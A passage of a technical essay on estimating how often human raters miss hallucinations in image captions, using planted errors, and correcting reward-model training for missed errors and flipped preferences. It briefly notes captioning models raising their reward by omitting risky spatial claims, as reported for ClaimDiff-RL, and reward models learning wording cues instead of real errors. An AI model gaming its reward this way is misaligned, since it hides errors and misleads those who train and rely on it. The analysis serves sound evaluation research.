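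A later search had the opposite problem. In *Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (2020), Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues included simulated lenses of every difficulty, even some that nobody could see. They also showed volunteers pictures with the galaxy's light removed. Volunteers found 90% of the easy simulated lenses and a third of the hard ones. About 60% were easy, so overall recall was roughly 67%. Yet the volunteers found 49 of 52 known lenses, or 94%. Those lenses came from earlier searches, which probably favoured visible ones. Still, applying the 67% to them would have greatly overestimated how many the volunteers missed.

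For captions, the more worrying case is recall that is too high. If raters catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, a true base rate of 20% produces a flag rate of

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 10%.

The team believes recall is 60%, so it calculates (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.55, or about 9%. This corrected figure is further from the truth than the uncorrected flag rate. The team would also give each unflagged label a 4% probability of being false, when the real figure is about 16%.

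The usual interval does not account for this. With the same test as before, it would run from about 4% to 14% and exclude the true value. Planting more errors of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A gap of this size is worth taking seriously given the earlier comparisons of planted and natural errors, although those mostly tested AI models.

A team that doubts its recall figure can report results for a range of recall values, as Edwards and colleagues suggest when good validation data are missing. With a flag rate of 10%, the base rate is 9% if recall is 60%, 14% if it is 40%, and 20% if it is 30%. A range of 9% to 20% is less precise than a single number, but it includes the true base rate as long as recall is between 30% and 60%.

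The team can also check its prediction by asking experts to review 300 randomly chosen unflagged statements. If the 4% is right, the experts should find about 12 errors. If they find 47, the recall figure is badly wrong. Experts miss some errors too, so finding only 12 would be weaker evidence that the recall figure is right.

Experts can instead review a random sample of all the statements, flagged and unflagged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method, PPI++, that combines such a sample with the cheaper labels:

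base rate = share false in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample).

λ sets how much the estimate relies on the raters' flags. If experts find that 22% of the sample is false, and raters flagged 12% of the sample but 10% of all statements, a λ of 0.5 lowers the estimate by half the two-point difference, to 21%. This method does not use recall on planted errors, so unrealistic planted errors cannot distort the estimate. But it requires a new expert-checked sample for every captioning model. Recall measured on planted errors can be reused for a new model if raters catch that model's errors as often as they caught the planted ones.

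## How measured recall is used to train a visual reward model

A corrected error count describes a whole batch of captions, but a reward model learns from individual labels, some of which are wrong. A team that knows its raters' recall and false-alarm rate can adjust how much each label counts in training. No published visual reward model appears to do this with rates measured on planted errors, so most of the calculations below use hypothetical raters. The right correction depends on whether raters marked false statements or chose between answers.

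### Marks on false statements

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, an early dataset of annotators' marks on image descriptions. The model InstructBLIP described each of 4,000 photographs four times, and ten annotators marked passages as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective interpretation. Any words an annotator left unmarked counted as accurate, so a missed error entered the training data labelled as accurate.

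Annotators had to reach 85% accuracy in a training course to qualify, but this sets only a loose minimum for recall. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated. If the course had the same share of false passages, an annotator who raised no false alarms could have passed while missing half of the false passages.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether each sentence contained an inaccurate passage. They then had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each of 50 new images and kept the one with the best average score for each image. Human raters judged 87% of the content in these descriptions accurate, compared with 71% without this selection. These raters followed the same instructions as the original annotators, so both groups could have missed the same kinds of error.

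Testing a reward model on rater labels held back from training has a similar weakness. Suppose 20% of statements are false, half of these errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and raters catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A reward model that judged every statement correctly would match 88% of the labels. One that flagged the easy errors but accepted the hard ones would match 92%, so the test would favour the worse model. Testing on planted errors avoids this because the answer key does not depend on what raters noticed.

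One version of Gunjal and colleagues' reward model treated analysis as accurate and tended to score subjective remarks very highly. They switched to a version with a separate class for analysis. They also saw hints that training made descriptions slightly more generic, which means fewer details that could be wrong.

Later datasets are larger and label smaller units. *HalLoc* (2025), for example, has 155,000 samples with labels for individual tokens. A missed error does the same harm there, because its tokens are labeled as accurate.

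### Choices between answers

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. For their 2023 datasets, LLaVA-RLHF asked people to compare answers, while RLHF-V asked them to correct false passages and paired each original answer with its corrected version.

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set, with more than 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions on images and video. Over 50 annotators scored answers for faithfulness to the picture, helpfulness and ethics, then ranked them and gave reasons. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. Eight experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples. The description of these checks includes no catch rate, so it is unclear how many false statements the annotators accepted.

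To train on a pair, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the loss is

L = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of other answer),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's, whether or not the rater chose correctly.

Zhang and colleagues' reward model also learned to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. For training, GPT-4o expanded the annotators' short reasons into fuller critiques, with instructions not to add new points. On 170 test pairs, the model picked the annotators' preferred answer 75% of the time when trained on scores alone and 85% with the expanded critiques. When it received the annotators' own critiques at test time, it did so 93% of the time.

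A model can learn from a critique why an answer is bad, but only if the annotator noticed the problem. If an annotator overlooks a false count, the critique won't mention it, and the reward model learns to write critiques that leave out such errors. The 93% also measures agreement with the annotators, whose critiques partly reveal their preference.

On a second benchmark, this reward model scored about four points below GPT-4o on general questions (45.0 vs. 49.1) but 17 points below it on hallucination (50.5 vs. 67.6). Missed errors in the training labels could have contributed to the hallucination gap, but so could the reward model's much smaller size.

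### A corrected loss for marks

For marks, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, provide a correction that uses recall and the false-alarm rate directly. Let L(error) be the loss the reward model would incur on a statement labelled as an error, and L(correct) its loss if the label were "correct". Ordinary training uses L(error) for flagged statements and L(correct) for the rest. The corrected version uses

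flagged: [(1 − f) L(error) − (1 − r) L(correct)] / (r − f)

unflagged: [r L(correct) − f L(error)] / (r − f).

With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flagged statement contributes 1.73 L(error) − 0.73 L(correct), and an unflagged one contributes 1.09 L(correct) − 0.09 L(error). On average, the negative terms cancel the effect of wrong labels.

To check this for a false statement, multiply the flagged formula by r and the unflagged one by 1 − r, then add them. L(error) ends up with a weight of

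[r(1 − f) − (1 − r)f] / (r − f) = 1,

and L(correct) with a weight of

[−r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r] / (r − f) = 0.

A rater flags a correct statement with probability f and leaves it unflagged with probability 1 − f. Averaged over these two outcomes, L(error) has weight 0 and L(correct) has weight 1. For both erroneous and correct statements, the average loss equals the loss that a perfect rater's label would give.

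The result also agrees with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the earlier example, raters flagged 160 of 1,000 statements. Across the 160 flagged and 840 unflagged statements, the total weight is 200 on L(error) and 800 on L(correct), which matches the corrected count of 200 errors.

The correction is right on average, but individual statements can be far off. For a given statement, the flagged and unflagged versions differ by [L(error) − L(correct)] / (r − f). The variance for a false statement is therefore

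r(1 − r) [L(error) − L(correct)]² / (r − f)².

The table gives the weights for three levels of recall, with f at 5%. The last column is the variance when L(error) and L(correct) differ by 1.

| Recall | Flagged statement | Unflagged statement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.73 L(error) − 0.73 L(correct) | 1.09 L(correct) − 0.09 L(error) | 0.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 L(error) − 2.8 L(correct) | 1.2 L(correct) − 0.2 L(error) | 3.4 |
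| 10% | 19 L(error) − 18 L(correct) | 2 L(correct) − L(error) | 36 |

At 10% recall, a team would need about 45 times as many false statements as at 60% to average out the noise equally well, and each false alarm would count as 19 errors. Natarajan and colleagues' bound on how far the trained model can fall short includes a term proportional to 1 / (r − f), so the guarantee also weakens as recall falls.

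*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. This is a problem because, with the usual logarithmic loss, a reward model can lower the loss on a flagged statement without limit by assigning an ever higher probability to the statement being false. Similar statements with different labels normally limit this, but a large model may memorise individual labels. A team could limit how certain the predictions can become, or stop training early.

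Natarajan and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that avoids negative weights. It multiplies the loss by 1 − α for flagged statements and by α for unflagged ones, where

α = (r + f) / 2.

With the same raters, α is 0.325, so a flag counts about twice as much as its absence. This makes sense because few correct statements get a flag, while an unflagged statement may well be a missed error. The method aims to classify each statement correctly as true or false, but it does not produce accurate probabilities, which a reward model needs if it ranks captions by how likely they are to contain an error.

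In their tests, the researchers flipped labels at random. On one artificial dataset, their methods classified more than 88% of examples correctly even with 40% of the labels flipped. They tuned the noise rates by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. If a caption team's held-back labels come from the same raters as its training labels, the team could choose the value that best reproduces those raters' blind spots.

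*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) suggests a way to estimate label error rates from the noisy labels alone. It shows that the probability of seeing a label on an item is never lower than the rate at which that label appears by mistake. For captions, if recall r is the same for every error, even the most obviously false statement goes unflagged at least 1 − r of the time. But recall varies. If raters catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, an estimate based on the easiest errors would put recall at 90% for both. Planting errors of both types gives a separate measure of recall on the hard ones.

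The correction also depends on planted errors being realistic. If the team measures a recall of 60% but raters catch only 30% of natural errors, a false statement contributes an average of 0.45 L(error) + 0.55 L(correct) to the loss. The reward model would still rate the statement as more likely correct than not. These weights are better than the 0.30 and 0.70 that uncorrected labels would give, but far from a full correction.

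### How often a choice is wrong

When raters choose between two answers, recall has to be converted into a flip rate, the chance that a rater prefers the wrong answer. Suppose only one answer contains an error. The rater notices it 60% of the time and wrongly objects to the correct answer 5% of the time. If the rater objects to only one answer, they choose the other. If they object to both or neither, they go by style and pick the wrong answer 70% of the time because it is more specific and reads better.

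| Rater objects to | Chance | Chance of a wrong choice in this case | Contribution to flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false answer | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the true answer | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Both | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Neither | 38% | 70% | 26.6% |

The label is wrong in about 31% of these pairs, mostly because the rater saw nothing wrong and chose by style. In general, with s as the chance of picking the false answer on style, the flip rate is

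(1 − r)f + s[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

If style favoured neither answer, s would be 50% and the flip rate about 22%. A team can estimate s by showing raters pairs with a planted error and counting how often they choose the false answer when they objected to both answers or neither. Pairs that differ by only one word are of little use for this, because the two styles are almost the same. The model should instead write a false answer that reads differently from the true one.

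The flip rate depends heavily on the type of error. With the recall figures invented earlier for four types, and the same f and s, the rates are:

| Error type | Recall | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 85% | 14% |
| Wrong attribute | 70% | 24% |
| Wrong count | 55% | 34% |
| Wrong spatial relation | 35% | 48% |

If recall falls below about 32%, raters choose the false answer more often than the true one. More labels of the same kind would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference.

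### Why random-flip corrections fit poorly

Several methods for training on noisy choices assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analyse one such method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the captioning model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They note that the approach also works for reward models.

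With a flip rate of ε, the method replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) L − ε L′] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the loss for the rater's choice and L′ the loss for the opposite choice. This is the correction for marks with r = 1 − ε and f = ε. It also becomes less precise as labels get noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order of

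√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters being trained. At a flip rate of 31%, the last factor is about 2.6. It would take nearly seven times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with perfect labels.

The researchers compared this with an older method that uses soft labels, treating the rater's choice as, say, 69% likely to be right instead of certain. Soft labels bias the loss, a problem the corrected version avoids. In tests on film reviews and on conversations with AI assistants, ordinary DPO got worse when the researchers added a lot of noise, and their version held up better than both ordinary DPO and soft labels. But they added the noise by flipping preference labels at random, as the method assumes.

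Random flips describe the inattentive rater in Liu and colleagues' study of golden questions fairly well, because that rater guesses on some pairs. A rater who guessed on 61% of pairs would also have a flip rate of about 31%, but the guesses would favour true and false answers equally. Guessing makes the training data noisier without teaching the reward model to prefer falsehoods.

Raters miss some kinds of error more often than others. In the example, the flip rate would be 10% for easy errors, where recall is 90%, and 51% for hard errors, where recall is 30%. The flip rate also depends on style. If the false answer were the duller of the two, so that s was 30%, the flip rate for hard errors would be only 24%. Wrong labels are therefore most common when a false answer reads well and its error is hard to check, and the reward model learns to score those answers too highly.

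Using the average flip rate of 31% for every pair does not fix this. For hard errors, the corrected loss would on average give a weight of 0.53 to preferring the false answer and 0.47 to preferring the true one, because a single value of ε below 50% cannot reverse a preference that most raters got wrong. For easy errors, it would give 1.53 to the true answer and −0.53 to the false one, pushing the scores further apart than perfect labels would.

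*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the assumption of equal flip rates with a separate flip probability for each pair, estimated from the content and how the two answers relate. This fits missed errors better, but the paper attributes most noise to outside causes such as distraction or tampering, not to people's judgement. If nearly every rater prefers the same false answer, the labels look consistent, and a method that relies on them is unlikely to detect the flips. Researchers who plant the errors can detect the high flip rate for such pairs because they know which answer is false.

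### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to correct for errors in raters' marks is to train on soft labels, using the probabilities from Bayes' rule. With the earlier raters and a base rate of 20%, a flagged statement gets a label of 75% and an unflagged one 9.5%. Soft labels reduce the difference between true and false statements. Even a reward model that could tell the two apart perfectly would learn to give false statements an average error probability of 49% and true ones 13%, compared with 60% and 5% if it were trained on plain labels. Soft labels are therefore better for showing how uncertain a dataset is than for helping a reward model separate true statements from false ones.

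Using a separate recall for each error type may lead a reward model trained on the resulting labels to give lower scores to spatial statements in general. In the earlier example, an unflagged claim about where something is had a 15% chance of being false, compared with 4% for a claim that an object is present. The 15% applies equally to a true claim that a cup is beside a plate and to a false one. A captioner could then raise its reward by leaving out spatial statements, as the captioners in *ClaimDiff-RL* did with risky claims.

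Weighting labels by rater is useful when raters differ and the team has enough test results for each. If both raters have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the variance of the corrected loss suggests that labels from a rater with 80% recall should get roughly five to seven times the weight of labels from one with 40%. This ratio depends on accurate recall estimates, and ten planted errors per rater are too few to provide them.

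Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, combine both ideas, but use AI critics instead of human raters and answers to mathematics problems instead of captions. Four critics mark errors, and each token's training label is a weighted average of their marks. The researchers choose the weights that bring this average closest to a small set of reference labels. They also give rare error tokens more weight in training.

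The smallest detector had an F1 score of 63.6 on faulty answers from one set of problems, compared with 44 to 55 for three of the four critics and 71.4 for the best one. A detector trained on combined imperfect labels can therefore be better than most of the labellers. But on error-free answers it wrongly marked about 5% of tokens, while each critic wrongly marked at most 2%. Putting more weight on errors may have made it mark too many tokens.

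A weighted average can't recover an error that every critic missed, because all four marks are zero and the label is therefore zero whatever the weights. Min and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding answers whose final result is wrong, even if no critic found an error. A team with the data behind a chart could do something similar, but photographs seldom come with a final result to check.

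The same limit applies to every method that only reweights raters' labels. If raters never notice which way small figures in the background are facing, they flag true and false statements about it equally often. Recall then equals the false-alarm rate, so the corrected loss divides by zero and the soft label equals the base rate for such statements. The labels contain no information about which statements are false, so the team needs either better labels or examples whose answers it already knows.

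Weights that come from a reward model trained on the same labels can make a blind spot worse. Zhang and colleagues give a pair more influence when their reward model scores the two answers further apart. They set the strength of the update to

β(1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ))),

where δ is the difference in scores, β the usual strength, and w and k control how much and how fast it rises. They report that this improves results further, and it should reduce the influence of doubtful pairs. But if annotators consistently preferred fluent answers with a hidden error, the reward model would learn to score those answers far above the true ones, and the formula would give these pairs more weight.

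Discarding doubtful labels is common. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes removing 38% of samples, including 15% on which annotators could not agree which output was better. Agreement on the rest was substantial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (1 would be perfect). Such filtering removes many careless mistakes, but it keeps every pair on which all the annotators missed the same error.

The table compares discarding with giving raters more time, when half the pairs have easy errors and half have hard ones. The figures are calculated assuming that extra time raises recall on hard errors from 30% to 60%, and that two raters' judgments are independent for errors of the same difficulty.

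| Method | Wrong choices, easy errors | Wrong choices, hard errors | Wrong choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10% | 51% | 31% |
| Two raters, disagreements discarded | 1% | 52% | 21% |
| One rater with more time | 10% | 31% | 21% |

Giving raters extra time and discarding the pairs they disagree on leave the same share of wrong labels overall, but only extra time helps with the hard errors. Discarding also reduces the share of pairs with hard errors from half to 38%, because raters disagree more about those errors.

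Better tools, such as a zoom function for small text or a display of the values behind a chart, can raise recall just as more time can. For marks, raising recall from 60% to 80% cuts the variance of the corrected loss on false statements by almost two-thirds, about the same reduction as labelling nearly three times as many false statements. A team can use a new set of planted errors to test whether a tool achieves this gain before paying to use it on the whole dataset.

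If giving raters more time on every statement is too expensive, a second rater can review only the types of statement where recall is low. Suppose a batch of 1,000 statements contains 100 errors, and the quarter of statements about spatial relations contains half of them. At the recall rates in the table of error types, raters would miss 49 errors, about 32 of them spatial. The second rater would recheck only the accepted spatial statements, about a quarter of everything raters accepted. If this catches half of the remaining spatial errors, overall recall rises from 51% to 67%.

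It's hard to say which remedy gives the best reward model for the money. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls the relationship between annotation quality and later performance unclear. A direct test would be to train several reward models on the same captions, each with a different remedy, and compare them on natural errors that experts have found.

### Training on planted pairs

A team can also train the reward model on the planted errors themselves. The labels come from the answer key, so they mark even errors that every rater would miss. This differs from leaving test captions in the training data with the labels raters gave them.

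Researchers already plant errors to make training data, as with the word edits in *TLDR* and *ViCrit*. *Hal-Eval* (2024) had GPT-4 add four types of hallucination to image descriptions, then used the results to train a model that evaluates other models' outputs. When several answers were equally good, Zhang and colleagues' annotators added deliberate mistakes to create a worse one, so that the question would still produce a useful pair.

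Those pairs could also have been used to measure recall. If other annotators had judged some of them without knowing which answer contained the deliberate mistake, the share they got wrong would have been a first estimate of how often annotators choose wrongly. A team should keep the pairs it uses for this test separate from the pairs it uses for training.

Measured recall can help the team decide which errors to plant in training pairs. If raters catch 85% of invented objects but only 35% of wrong spatial relations, extra pairs are most useful for spatial relations, where raters' labels are least reliable. The pairs should cover different pictures and relations, because a reward model trained on a thousand edits from "beside" to "behind" might learn little more than to give lower scores to text containing "behind".

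The main risk is that the reward model learns to recognise edits instead of errors. If GPT-4 has edited every false answer but none of the true ones, the model can pick the true answer by its style without using the picture. It would then do well on held-out planted pairs and badly on natural errors.

Making neutral edits to the true answers, as with clean controls, partly removes the clue that an edited answer is the false one. The team can also include pairs in which the original answer contains a natural error and a person has corrected it. If half of the pairs have a planted error and half have a correction, always preferring the unedited answer gives an accuracy of 50%. Planted errors and corrections may still leave different traces in the wording, so the team should not rely on this balance alone.

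Even without such traces, planted pairs may be less useful than natural ones, as Nakada and colleagues' video experiment suggested. A sensible mixture would use planted pairs for errors that raters often miss, and corrected natural errors where experts have found enough of them.

The team can check whether the reward model relies on the pictures or the wording by testing it on the same pairs with and without the pictures. If it picks the true answer in 90% of planted pairs with the pictures and 85% without them, most of its success comes from the wording. The team should also test it on natural errors that experts found in captions raters had accepted. If it scores the corrected versions higher, it has learned something that was not in the raters' labels.
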